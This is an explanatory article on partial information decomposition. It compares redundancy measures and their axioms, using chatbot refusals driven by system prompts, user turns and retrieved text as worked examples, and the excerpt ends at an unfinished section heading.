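# Decomposing a model's behaviour into redundant, unique and synergistic contributions of its inputs

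## What the decomposition measures

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method in information theory for dividing up what several variables reveal about another variable. It separates the information that the variables share, the information that each supplies alone, and the information available only from the variables together. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced the method, with neurons' responses to a stimulus as one motivating case. Researchers have since applied it to gene regulation, labour markets and, more recently, language models.

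Suppose a chatbot refuses a request and an auditor wants to know which parts of the model's input the refusal depended on. The system prompt is text that the company deploying the model places before the conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts*, for example, include instructions on how its model Claude should word a refusal. The user turn is the message a person types, and retrieved text is any documents or search results the software adds to the input. The refusal may be due to the system prompt alone or the user turn alone. Either might have been enough, or both may have been needed. Developers care about the difference because they rank these parts. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command over instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on those rules, puts untrusted data at the bottom, where the model ignores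 it by default.

The auditor can use PID to answer a statistical version of their question. A single refusal has no distribution to decompose, so the auditor needs many runs with varied system prompts and user turns, and has to sort each prompt part and each output into categories. The prompt parts are the sources, the variables whose contributions the auditor wants to measure. The categorised output (refusal or answer, in the simplest case) is the target, the variable that the sources carry information about.

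### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is. For a target Y whose values y have probabilities p(y), it is

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1/p(y)),

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A model that refuses half of all requests has an output entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. If it refuses a quarter of them, the entropy is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.811 bits, because guessing "no refusal" is now usually right. A model that never refuses has an entropy of zero. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest thinking of entropy as the average number of yes/no questions it takes to find out the value.

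Mutual information is the average drop in that uncertainty when someone learns another variable:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Timme and Lapish illustrate this with two linked coins, each fair by itself, that land the same way up 80% of the time. The same numbers fit a model that refuses 80% of requests under a strict system prompt and 20% under a lenient one, with the two prompts equally common. Without the system prompt, the uncertainty about refusal is 1 bit. With it, 0.8 log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) = 0.72 bits remain, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. That may look small for a prompt that quadruples the refusal rate, but an observer who knows the prompt still guesses wrong one time in five.

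The figure doesn't show the direction of the prompt's effect. It would still be 0.28 bits if the lenient prompt produced the 80% and the strict prompt the 20%. The figure also depends on what the auditor chose to vary. If every run in a test set has the same system prompt, the system prompt has zero mutual information with the output, however heavily the model relies on it.

Conditional mutual information measures what one variable adds when another is already known:

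I(X₁;Y|X₂) = H(Y|X₂) − H(Y|X₁,X₂).

Conditional mutual information can be smaller or larger than ordinary mutual information, and Timme and Lapish give an example of each. In the first, three fair coins always land alike. Any two of them share 1 bit, but they share nothing once the third is known, because the third already determines both. In the second, two fair coins are independent, and a third shows heads whenever at least one of them does. The two independent coins share 0 bits, but they share 0.19 bits given the third, because if the third shows heads and one of the pair shows tails, the other must be heads.

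### Four atoms and three equations

Let X₁ be the system prompt, X₂ the user turn and Y the coded output. An auditor with enough data can calculate the information that each source alone provides about the output, I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y), and the information that the two provide jointly, I(X₁,X₂;Y). To calculate the joint information, the auditor treats the pair as one variable with a separate state for each combination of system prompt and user turn.

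Williams and Beer split the information that two sources jointly provide about a target into four amounts, called atoms. Redundant information, R, is what either source supplies on its own. Unique information, U₁ or U₂, is what one source supplies and the other does not. Synergistic information, S, is available only from the two together. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates redundancy and synergy with a pair of letters. A message is redundant if both letters contain it in plain text. It is synergistic if one letter contains the encrypted message and the other the instructions for decrypting it, because the recipient needs both to read it.

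The atoms add up to the measurable quantities like this:

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Redundant information appears in the equation for each source, because each source supplies it, but it counts only once in the joint total, because repeating it adds nothing. Synergistic information appears only in the joint total.

These are three equations with four unknowns. Conditional mutual information can't supply an independent fourth equation because, as *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from Multi-Source Interactions* points out, the conditional terms already follow from the three quantities above. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, show the connection through the chain rule, by which the joint information equals I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁). Subtracting the equation for X₁ from the joint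 one leaves I(X₂;Y|X₁) = U₂ + S. So an auditor who measures how much information the user turn adds to the system prompt gets the sum of the user turn's unique contribution and the synergy, and cannot separate the two.

The three totals do not determine the four atoms, because subtracting some number of bits from each unique atom and adding the same number to both redundancy and synergy leaves all three totals unchanged. For example, a model might refuse only when the system prompt is restrictive and the user asks a medical question, with each condition holding independently in half of the runs. The model then refuses in a quarter of runs, so its output has 0.811 bits of entropy, and knowing both sources removes all of it. Under a lenient system prompt the model always answers, and under a restrictive one it refuses half the time. Knowing only the system prompt therefore leaves an average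 of 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so the system prompt alone provides 0.311 bits. By symmetry, so does the user turn.

When the output is the logical AND of two fair bits, more than one decomposition fits the measurements. If redundancy is set to zero, each source has 0.311 bits of unique information and synergy is 0.189 bits. Setting redundancy to 0.311 bits instead leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. An auditor could therefore report that each part of the prompt makes a contribution of its own, or that neither does, and both reports would fit the measurements exactly. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, regard both solutions as defensible for this system. They also restate the general result that, if no atom is negative, redundancy can be no larger than the smaller of the two single-source informations.

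Determining all four atoms requires one more definition. Most proposals supply a formula for redundancy, called a redundancy measure, and get the other three atoms by subtraction. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to PID and find no consensus on which is best. Adding retrieved text as a third source raises the number of atoms from four to eighteen.

### The copy and the exclusive-or

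In some systems the three equations are enough, as long as the atoms cannot be negative, which Williams and Beer proved for their own version. The simplest is a target copied into both sources. Let Y be a fair bit and let X₁ and X₂ both equal Y. For a refusal, imagine a test set in which the system prompt forbids medical advice in exactly those runs where the user asks for it, which is half of them, and the model refuses in exactly those runs. Each source alone removes the full bit of uncertainty, and so does the pair:

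I(X₁;Y) = I(X₂;Y) = I(X₁,X₂;Y) = 1 bit.

Subtracting the equation for X₁ from the joint one gives U₂ + S = 0, so U₂ and S are both zero. Subtracting the equation for X₂ likewise gives U₁ = 0, so redundancy must be 1 bit.

This result describes the test set as much as the model. A model that obeyed only the system prompt would produce this table of runs, and so would a model that ignored the system prompt and refused every medical question. The redundant bit means that an observer could predict the refusal from either part. Saying which part the model used is a claim about mechanism, and Van Santen and colleagues note that such claims need assumptions from outside the distribution. The auditor could find out by running the missing combinations, such as a medical question under a system prompt that allows it.

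The exclusive-or of two bits equals 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. A chatbot that turns away off-topic questions behaves the same way. Suppose the system prompt makes it either a cooking or a coding assistant, the user asks about either cooking or coding, and all four combinations are equally common.

| System prompt (X₁) | User's question (X₂) | Output (Y) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
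| cooking assistant | cooking | answers | 1/4 |
| cooking assistant | coding | refuses | 1/4 |
| coding assistant | cooking | refuses | 1/4 |
| coding assistant | coding | answers | 1/4 |

The model refuses half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The chance of refusal is still a half if we know only that the model is a cooking assistant, or only that it is a coding assistant, so H(Y|X₁) is also 1 bit and I(X₁;Y) = 0. The same holds for the user's question, so I(X₂;Y) = 0. The two inputs together determine the output, so I(X₁,X₂;Y) = 1 bit. Since R + U₁ = 0 and R + U₂ = 0, redundancy and both unique atoms are zero. Some atom must account for the 1 bit, as Griffith and Koch (2012) point out in their treatment of this case in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, and synergy is the only one left. An auditor who tallied refusal rates by system prompt, then by user question, would find 50% in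 every row and might conclude that neither input affected refusals.

In a simple case of unique information, the system prompt alone determines the output and the user turn does not affect it. The three mutual informations are then 1, 0 and 1 bits, and the equations assign the whole bit to U₁.

Van Santen and colleagues prove that the equations determine a unique set of nonnegative atoms only when one of the sources carries no information about the target, or none beyond what the other already carries. The copy, the exclusive-or and the single-source case all meet that condition, but the medical chatbot with the AND rule does not, and neither would most collections of prompts in which both parts have some influence of their own.

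### Why a net figure misleads

Before PID, researchers had a single number for this purpose. McGill proposed interaction information in 1954, and Bell proposed co-information in 2003. For three variables the two are the same quantity with opposite signs, as Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, explain. Co-information is

C = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y).

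Researchers read a positive value as redundancy and a negative one as synergy. That works for the copy, where C = 1 + 1 − 1 = +1 bit, and for the exclusive-or, where C = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 bit. But putting the atoms into the formula gives

C = (R + U₁) + (R + U₂) − (R + U₁ + U₂ + S) = R − S.

Co-information is therefore the difference between redundancy and synergy, so equal amounts of the two cancel. This was Williams and Beer's main criticism of interaction information, and they gave an example in which half a bit of each gives a value of zero.

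Griffith and Koch built a starker example by combining the copy and the exclusive-or. For a chatbot equivalent, suppose the auditor codes each output's language, French or English, and whether it is a refusal. The system prompt and the user turn are always in the same language, and the model replies in that language. It refuses when the question is off-topic for the deployment, as in the table. Both languages are equally common, independently of the subjects. Each source alone reveals the language, which is 1 bit, and nothing about refusal. Together they reveal both features, which is 2 bits. Co-information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, even though the output's language is fully redundant and the refusal fully synergistic. Griffith and Koch found that in their system the balance is zero for every value of the target, so the zero does not result from averaging across those values.

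In a different chatbot, the system prompt determines only the language of the reply, and the user's question determines only whether the model refuses. Language and refusal vary independently, each with two equally likely values. Each source again provides 1 bit and the pair provides 2 bits, so co-information is again zero. But on any ordinary reading, this chatbot has no redundancy or synergy, only one unique bit from each source.

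For an auditor asking about refusals, these are opposite findings. The user turn alone determines whether one chatbot refuses, but in the other it determines nothing about refusal without the system prompt. All three mutual informations are the same for both chatbots, so a redundancy measure that used only those numbers would give both the same atoms. To distinguish them, a measure has to use the full joint distribution to account for which feature of the output each source predicts.

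## Competing definitions of redundant information

The last section ended with two chatbots. In one, which we will call the shared-language chatbot, the parts of the prompt are always in the same language. In the other, the split chatbot, the system prompt sets the language and the user turn determines whether the chatbot refuses. The split chatbot is an example of the two-bit copy, in which the sources are two independent fair bits and the target is the pair of them. The redundancy in a two-bit copy is 1 bit, 0.415 bits or zero, depending on the measure.

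### I-min and the minimum rule

Williams and Beer published a redundancy measure, I-min, together with their framework. It starts from specific information, the amount that a source X provides about one particular target value y:

I(X;y) = Σ p(x|y) log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)], summing over x.

For each target value, I-min takes the smaller of the two sources' specific informations, and then averages over target values:

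R = Σ p(y) min[I(X₁;y), I(X₂;y)], summing over y.

I-min is meant to be an amount of information that an observer with only one of the sources gets, at minimum, about the model's output, whatever that output is. An auditor can compute it from the joint probabilities of each source with the output, without knowing how the sources relate to each other.

Suppose a model refuses, answers or asks a clarifying question, each in a third of runs. The system prompt reveals only whether the output is a refusal, and the user turn reveals only whether it is a clarifying question. When the model refuses, the system prompt raises the probability of that output from 1/3 to 1, a gain of 1.585 bits. The user turn rules out only a clarifying question, so it raises the probability to 1/2, a gain of 0.585 bits. For a clarifying question the two figures swap, and for an answer each source provides 0.585 bits.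 I-min averages the smaller figure over the three outputs. That figure is 0.585 bits each time, so I-min is also 0.585 bits.

The minimum rule (MMI) ignores the individual target values and compares the two averages:

R = min[I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)].

In the same example, each source has 0.918 bits of mutual information with the output, so the minimum rule counts all of it as redundant. Neither source is assigned any unique information, even though only the system prompt can identify a refusal. The rule never assigns unique information to the less informative source, whatever it is informative about.

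The minimum rule is popular because it needs just two numbers. Van Santen and colleagues prove that it is the only measure that uses only those numbers and never produces a negative atom. It also gives the largest redundancy that nonnegative atoms allow and, because R − S is fixed, the largest synergy. They simulated yes/no targets whose log-odds were a sum of contributions from two sources, with no interaction term. The minimum rule still assigned more than 1% of the joint information to synergy in 86% of cases. In 46% of cases, another nonnegative decomposition would have assigned none. An auditor who uses this rule to show that two prompt parts work in combination is therefore using the measure most favourable to that claim.

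For the two-bit copy, both measures give 1 bit of redundancy. Each source provides 1 bit about every target value, so the minimum is always 1 bit. Subtraction then gives zero unique information for each source and 1 bit of synergy. Both measures give the same values for all four atoms of the shared-language chatbot, so neither distinguishes the two chatbots.

### BROJA and the Blackwell order

The BROJA measure takes its name from the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay, and Griffith and Koch arrived at it independently. Its motivation comes from decision theory. Suppose one person sees only the user turn, another sees only the system prompt, and each has to make a decision whose payoff depends on the output. If the person with the system prompt can do at least as well in every such decision, the user turn should have no unique information. Whether that holds depends only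 on the two source-target tables. BROJA therefore considers every joint distribution Q that has the same two tables as the real one, and picks the one that leaves the least unique information:

U₁ = min I_Q(X₁;Y|X₂), over all Q with Q(x₁,y) = P(x₁,y) and Q(x₂,y) = P(x₂,y).

Redundancy is then I(X₁;Y) − U₁.

In the two-bit copy, the target value determines both sources, so only the real distribution matches both source-target tables. U₁ is therefore that distribution's I(X₁;Y|X₂), which is 1 bit, and redundancy and synergy are both zero. For the shared-language chatbot, BROJA gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, as intended. So the two source-target tables are enough to distinguish the chatbots.

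BROJA gives an odd answer when only one source is informative at a time. Suppose each run contains one instruction, either to refuse or to answer, and the model follows it. Half the time the instruction is in the system prompt and the user turn has none, and half the time it is the other way round. Each part provides half a bit, but never in the same run as the other. The two source-target tables are identical, so BROJA minimises over distributions that include one in which the two parts always match. It therefore gives half a bit of redundancy, half a bit of synergy and no unique information. Liardi and colleagues record the general criticism that this minimisation can introduce correlation between the sources that is not in the data.

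Kolchinsky's measure uses the same decision theory more directly. In the Blackwell order, a signal Q is no more informative about Y than a source X if someone could produce Q from X by adding noise that doesn't depend on Y:

p(q|y) = Σ k(q|x) p(x|y), summing over x, for some fixed set of noise probabilities k.

Redundancy is the largest I(Q;Y) over all signals Q that are no more informative than X₁ and no more informative than X₂. Like BROJA, the measure takes the two source-target tables as input. It gives 0 bits for the two-bit copy and 1 bit for the shared-language chatbot.

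The weakness of the Blackwell measure is that a small change in the probabilities can make it jump. Let two fair bits match in 99% of runs, and let the target be the pair. BROJA gives 0.919 bits of redundancy, which is the mutual information between the sources, while the Blackwell measure gives zero. All four combinations of the bits occur, so a signal that someone could produce equally well from either source must have the same probabilities in all four, and therefore carries no information about the target. If the match rises to 100%, the Blackwell redundancy jumps to 1 bit. At 99%, subtracting the redundant and unique information from the joint information would also leave a synergy of −0.919 bits. Kolchinsky avoids this negative value by defining synergy separately, but the amounts then no longer have to add up to the joint information. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel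 Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, object that if redundant and unique information don't sum to what a source provides, at least one of them is misnamed.

### Pointwise measures

A pointwise decomposition assigns amounts of redundant, unique and synergistic information to each run, based on its particular inputs and output, then averages these amounts over runs. Estimating the probabilities still requires many runs.

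In the shared-exclusions measure, which Makkeh and colleagues proposed, redundancy is what two observers know in common. One sees that X₁ = x₁ and the other sees that X₂ = x₂. Both can be sure that at least one of these statements is true, and the measure asks how far that knowledge changes the probability of the actual output:

r(x₁,x₂;y) = log₂ [P(y | X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂) / P(y)].

When the split chatbot refuses in French, the shared knowledge is that the reply is in French or is a refusal. This rules out an answer in English and leaves three equally likely outputs, so the probability of the actual output rises from 1/4 to 1/3. The redundancy is log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, and the same calculation applies to every run.

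The calculation requires the full joint distribution, because the "or" depends on how often the two statements are true together. It still gives the same result for the shared-language chatbot. The shared knowledge again leaves three equally likely cases, only one of which has the right output, and the output's prior probability is also 1/4. So the measure assigns 0.415 bits of redundancy both to a system with a fully shared feature and to one with no shared feature.

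Ince's common change in surprisal is a pointwise measure that computes the co-information of the particular values in each run. It keeps this term only if the change in surprisal (the log of 1 over the output's probability) has the same sign for each source, the pair and the overlap. It then averages the terms over the most random distribution that has the same three pairwise tables as the data. This gives zero for the split chatbot and 1 bit for the shared-language one. But if the output is a fair bit and each source copies it with independent 10% errors, each source provides 0.531 bits and the measure gives about 0.58 bits of redundancy, more than either source has. The measure is also discontinuous because each term is either kept or dropped, so a small sampling error can change the result abruptly.

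### The "do" measure

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, give a formula that needs no search over distributions. They replace X₁ with an artificial source X₁′ that has the same relation to the target but is independent of X₂ given the target:

P(x₁′,x₂|y) = P(x₁|y) P(x₂|y).

Then R = I(X₁′;X₂) and U₁ = I(X₁′;Y|X₂). Any information that X₁′ and X₂ still share must come from the target, which both reflect.

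Liardi and colleagues call this the "do" measure, after the notation for interventions in Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference, but computing it requires no interventions. Its redundancy is calculated from the same two observed tables that BROJA uses, so it gives an auditor no more basis for causal conclusions than BROJA does.

The "do" measure does not count all the information in identical sources as redundant. Let X₁ and X₂ be the same noisy copy of a fair bit, with 10% errors. Each provides 0.531 bits, all of which ought to be redundant because neither source adds anything to the other. Van Santen and colleagues calculate a redundancy of 0.320 bits, which leaves 0.211 bits "unique" to each source and a synergy of −0.211 bits. This happens because the measure uses an artificial source whose errors are independent of X₂'s, whereas the real source makes the same errors as X₂. Lyu and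 colleagues prove that their measure satisfies every axiom they list, but their version of monotonicity omits the requirement that adding a duplicate source changes nothing. The "do" measure fails that requirement in the review.

The table gives the redundancy in bits for four of the systems discussed so far. "AND refusal" is the medical chatbot from the last section, which refuses only when the system prompt is restrictive and the question is medical.

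| Measure | Split chatbot (two-bit copy) | Shared-language chatbot | AND refusal | Instruction in one part at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-min | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Minimum rule | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| BROJA | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Blackwell order | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Common change in surprisal | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| "Do" measure | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

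### What the two-bit copy should give

Soon after Williams and Beer's paper appeared, Harder and colleagues argued that redundancy in the two-bit copy should be zero, because one source reveals only the first bit of the target and the other reveals only the second. I-min gives a redundancy of 1 bit because it compares only the amount of information each source provides, not whether the information is the same. Harder and colleagues proposed an identity property, which requires redundancy to equal the mutual information between the sources when the target is a copy of both. For independent bits, this is zero.

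The argument for a positive answer starts by renaming the target's four values A, B, C and D. Information measures aren't supposed to depend on labels, and the new labels don't mark any part of the target as belonging to one source. Suppose the value is A. Each source rules out two of the other values and raises the probability of A from 1/4 to 1/2. Finn and Lizier argue that the two sources have therefore provided the same information about whether A happened, and their pointwise measure gives 1 bit, as I-min does. Matthias and colleagues defend the intermediate figure of 0.415 bits, arguing that it is exactly what two observers would know in common.

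Renaming doesn't settle the matter, because BROJA is also indifferent to labels and still gives zero. Under any labels, one source separates A and B from C and D, while the other separates A and C from B and D. What remains is a disagreement about which question redundancy should answer. If the question is how far each source raised the probability of what actually happened, then the sources did the same thing. If it is whether one source could stand in for the other, they are not interchangeable at all: someone who wants to predict refusals from the split chatbot needs the user turn and has no use for the system prompt. An auditor's question is usually of the second kind, so I-min and the minimum rule are poor choices when the coded output has several features. (With three or more sources the identity property runs into trouble of its own, which the next section covers.)

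Liardi and colleagues checked all 19 measures against about 20 proposed properties, and gave a proof or counterexample for each result not already in the literature. BROJA satisfies the most properties (16) and common change in surprisal the fewest (5). These counts don't rank the measures by quality, since some properties imply others and a user may care about only two or three. The review also doesn't test how the measures behave on real data.

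### Why redundancy has no chain rule

One of the properties in the review is a chain rule over the target. Mutual information has one: the information that a prompt provides about a two-token response is the information about the first token plus the information about the second token given the first. The corresponding rule for redundancy would be

R(Y₁,Y₂) = R(Y₁) + R(Y₂|Y₁),

where the last term is the redundancy about Y₂ among runs with the same Y₁, averaged over the values of Y₁.

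Liardi et al. and Matthias et al. independently proved that no measure can satisfy both this rule and Williams and Beer's founding axioms. Under these axioms, the redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target, the order of the sources doesn't matter, and adding a source never increases redundancy (and leaves it unchanged if the new source determines one already included). It follows that a source with no information about the target has zero redundancy with any other source, and that the redundancy of two sources that each determine the target is all of the target's information. The proof relies on both results.

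The chatbot from the last section is either a cooking or a coding assistant and refuses off-topic questions. Suppose each reply also states which assistant it is. The target then has two components, the assistant's name and the verdict (answer or refusal). The name is a copy of the system prompt, and the verdict is the exclusive-or of the system prompt and the question's subject.

The user's question is independent of the name, so the redundancy about the name is zero. Among runs with the same name, the system prompt is constant and provides no information, so the redundancy about the verdict is also zero, for a total of 0 bits.

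If we start with the verdict instead, the redundancy is zero, because neither source alone provides any information about it. Among runs with the same verdict, however, each source determines the other. For example, if the model answered, the question's subject must match the assistant. Either source then determines the name, which is still equally likely to take either of its two values, so the redundancy at this step is 1 bit and the total is 1 bit.

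The target is the same in both calculations, so a redundancy measure that obeyed the axioms and the chain rule would have to assign it both 0 bits and 1 bit. Conditioning on the verdict turns two unrelated sources into copies of each other. Mutual information with a single source is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how that source relates to another. The argument uses only two sources and two fair bits, and it doesn't rely on the disputed identity property.

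So under any measure that keeps the founding axioms, an auditor cannot in general find the redundancy about a response by adding up the redundancy about each token. For the reply above, BROJA gives zero redundancy about the whole, because the name and verdict together are a relabelled two-bit copy, but the token-by-token sum is 1 bit if the verdict comes first. I-min has the opposite mismatch, giving 1 bit for the whole reply but a sum of zero if the name comes first. Each per-token figure is still valid for its own token, even though the sum doesn't describe the response.

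Language models write their tokens in order, so one could define redundancy as the sum in that order. Matthias and colleagues construct such a decomposition, in which every atom is nonnegative. It gives each source 1 bit of unique information if the name comes first, but 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy if the verdict comes first. Two models that conveyed the same facts in a different order would therefore get different decompositions.

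Coding a response in more detail can also lower its redundancy. In the AND refusal, BROJA gives a redundancy of 0.311 bits if the auditor records only whether the model refused. If the replies also mention the policy in force and the subject of the question, and the auditor codes both, the target becomes a two-bit copy of the inputs and the redundancy drops to zero. Bertschinger and colleagues noticed early on that I-min can fall in the same way.

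### Negative atoms

The shared-exclusions measure does obey the chain rule. For the reply with a name and a verdict, it gives 0.415 + 0 bits taking the name first and −0.585 + 1 bits taking the verdict first, so the total is 0.415 bits in either order. The drawback is that the redundancy about the verdict is negative.

The negative figure means that what observers of the two inputs both know is misleading about the output. In one run, the cooking assistant gets a cooking question and answers it. One observer sees only the system prompt and the other sees only the question. Both know that the assistant is for cooking, the question is about cooking, or both. Three equally likely combinations fit this, and the model answers in only one of them, so the probability of the actual output falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The shared knowledge therefore contributes log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits. Each observer's full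 observation brings the probability back to 1/2, which the measure counts as 0.585 bits of unique information for each input. The remaining 0.415 bits are synergy, whereas every nonnegative decomposition assigns the whole 1 bit to synergy.

Individual observations often mislead in this way. Mutual information is never negative, because on average a source can't mislead an observer who knows the probabilities. Knowledge shared by two observers can mislead even on average, and Matthias and colleagues think that this can justify negative atoms, though they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the measure. The justification is fairly good for shared exclusions, since each atom splits into an informative and a misinformative part, neither of which is ever negative. The −0.211 bits of synergy from the "do" measure are harder to defend, because two identical sources have no combined effect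 that could mislead anyone, and the figure comes from comparing the real sources with artificial ones.

Negative atoms are common. Van Santen and colleagues generated 800 random distributions and found that the measures that allow negative atoms produced at least one negative atom in 26% to 97% of cases, depending on the measure and the type of distribution. A user might accept negative atoms when the question is about individual runs, such as whether a retrieved document made a particular refusal look less likely, or when the results for separate parts of a response have to add up. They don't suit a report that divides a refusal's information into percentages, because a negative atom pushes some of the other shares above what the sources provide.

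### Choosing a measure

Liardi and colleagues suggest starting with how independent sources should behave. A user who expects two independent sources to contribute separately to a target that copies them should require zero redundancy on the two-bit copy, which rules out I-min, the minimum rule and shared exclusions. It also helps to ask whether the sources jointly build the target or are overlapping observations of something that already exists, because a measure suited to one case can appear to fail when judged by the other. The parts of a prompt jointly build the output, which favours requiring zero redundancy on the two-bit copy.

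Whether atoms need to be nonnegative depends on how the user interprets them. Nonnegativity is essential if an atom stands for an amount of information that someone could transmit or use. It matters less if the atoms describe how observations change beliefs. A user who wants to analyse a composite target piece by piece needs the chain rule and has to accept negative atoms to get it.

The review recommends continuity for noisy data, so that small errors in the estimated probabilities cause only small errors in the atoms. It also recommends additivity, which means that the redundancy of two independent systems combined is the sum of their separate redundancies. BROJA is the only one of the 19 measures that is continuous, additive and nonnegative for two sources and also gives zero redundancy on the two-bit copy. It is therefore a sensible default when the sources are two parts of a prompt and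 the target is a coded refusal. But if the test set puts instructions in one part at a time, a pointwise measure is also worth computing, because those instructions would count as redundant under BROJA.

The type of data also limits which measures can be used. Some measures are defined only for discrete variables, others only for Gaussian ones, and few extend to continuous variables in general. Several discrete measures also require every combination of values to have a nonzero probability. A test set in which the system prompt and the user turn are always in the same language would not meet this requirement.

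## Why three or more sources are harder

BROJA, the default measure suggested in the last section, and the "do" measure both work only for two sources. But a chatbot that reads search results has at least three prompt parts. The third part adds fourteen atoms, and some properties that a two-source measure can have together become incompatible.

### The redundancy lattice

With three sources, an observer may be able to get the same information in different ways. For example, they might be able to tell whether the model refused from the retrieved text alone, and also from the system prompt and the user turn together, even if neither of those two is informative alone. Williams and Beer therefore label each atom with the groups of sources that are enough to obtain it. If the system prompt is source 1, the user turn source 2 and the retrieved text source 3, the atom in this example is {3}{12}.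 Three sources give eighteen atoms, six of which are listed below.

| Atom | Where an observer can get the information |
|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | From any one of the three parts |
| {1} | Only from the system prompt. The user turn and the retrieved text do not reveal it even together |
| {3}{12} | From the retrieved text alone, or from the system prompt and user turn combined |
| {12} | Only by combining the system prompt and the user turn, as with the cooking and coding assistants when the retrieved text is irrelevant |
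| {12}{13}{23} | From any two parts but no single one, like a safe that any two of three keyholders can open |
| {123} | Only from all three parts together |

No group in a label may contain another. A label such as {1}{12} would be pointless, because anyone who has sources 1 and 2 already has source 1. With three sources, eighteen labels meet this condition.

The labels form an ordering called the redundancy lattice. One label is below another if every group in the higher label contains some group in the lower one. For example, {1}{2} is below {1}{23}, because group 1 contains source 1 and group 23 contains source 2. Either group in the higher label therefore provides the information in the lower atom. {1}{2}{3} is at the bottom of the lattice and {123} is at the top.

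A redundancy measure gives a cumulative amount R for each label, which includes the atoms below it. Möbius inversion recovers the atoms by working upwards and subtracting:

atom(α) = R(α) − Σ atom(β), summing over all labels β below α.

The atom {1}{2}{3} has nothing below it, so it equals the redundancy among all three parts. Subtracting it from the redundancy between the system prompt and the user turn gives {1}{2}, and subtracting it from the redundancy between the system prompt and the retrieved text gives {1}{3}. For {1}{23}, the auditor merges the user turn and retrieved text into one source, calculates its redundancy with the system prompt, and subtracts the three atoms already found. Subtracting all four atoms from I(X₁;Y) leaves {1}, the information unique to the system prompt.

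Matthias and colleagues give the number of atoms for n sources as the nth Dedekind number minus two, while only 2ⁿ − 1 mutual informations constrain them.

| Sources | Atoms | Measurable mutual informations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |

A redundancy measure has to supply one missing number for two sources and eleven for three. Williams and Beer put the count for eight sources at more than 5 × 10²². Closed formulas for Gaussian data make each amount quicker to calculate but don't reduce their number.

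### Three one-bit atoms in a two-bit total

Rauh and colleagues found a three-source system in which several popular assumptions contradict each other. A small change to the cooking and coding chatbot produces a version of this system. Suppose a search step adds a policy note to the prompt. The note reads "off topic" if the question doesn't suit the assistant and "on topic" if it does, so it is the exclusive-or of the system prompt and the user's question. The reply states which assistant it is, what the question is about, and whether the question is off topic. Any two of these facts determine the third, so there are four equally likely replies, and the prompt provides 2 bits about the reply.

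The system prompt and the note are independent, because each assistant gets off-topic questions half the time. Together they determine the reply, so the reply is a relabelled two-bit copy of them. A measure that gives zero redundancy for the two-bit copy must therefore give zero for this pair. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs.

Each part of the prompt provides 1 bit about the reply. Neither of the other two parts provides any of that bit alone, but together they provide all of it, because they determine the first part. The system prompt's bit therefore belongs in {1}{23}, the user turn's in {2}{13} and the note's in {3}{12}. These three atoms add up to 3 bits, but the whole prompt provides only 2 bits about the reply, so some other atom must be negative.

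Matthias and colleagues reduce the resulting theorem to three assumptions. The first is that no atom is negative. The second, independent identity, is that two independent sources have zero redundancy about a target that copies them both. The third, re-encoding invariance, is that relabelling the values of a source or the target does not change the decomposition. No PID satisfies all three with three or more sources. (The definition of a PID already requires that the atoms belonging to each mutual information add up to it.) Rauh and colleagues had also assumed monotonicity and a stronger identity property, and had used re-encoding invariance without stating it. BROJA satisfies all three assumptions when there are only two sources.

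Dropping any one of the three removes the contradiction. I-min violates independent identity. It assigns 1 bit to {1}{2}{3} and 1 bit to {12}{13}{23}, so it treats three pairwise independent parts as sources of the same bit. Kolchinsky's Blackwell measure violates nonnegativity if the auditor uses Möbius inversion to get the atoms. It then assigns 1 bit to each of the three atoms in the argument above and −1 bit to {12}{13}{23}.

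Another option is to give up re-encoding invariance. Liardi and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by Chicharro, in which redundancy depends on what the target is composed of. A reply that states three facts could then have a different decomposition from one that states two, even if each reply determines the other. Matthias and colleagues consider giving up invariance the least acceptable choice, because nobody should be more certain about tomorrow's temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit.

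The counterexample requires a target with at least four values, so it can't arise when the auditor codes only whether the model refused. Matthias and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule out a measure with all three properties on some restricted class of distributions. The conflict is a more immediate problem for an auditor who codes several features of each reply.

### Can any rule recover the total?

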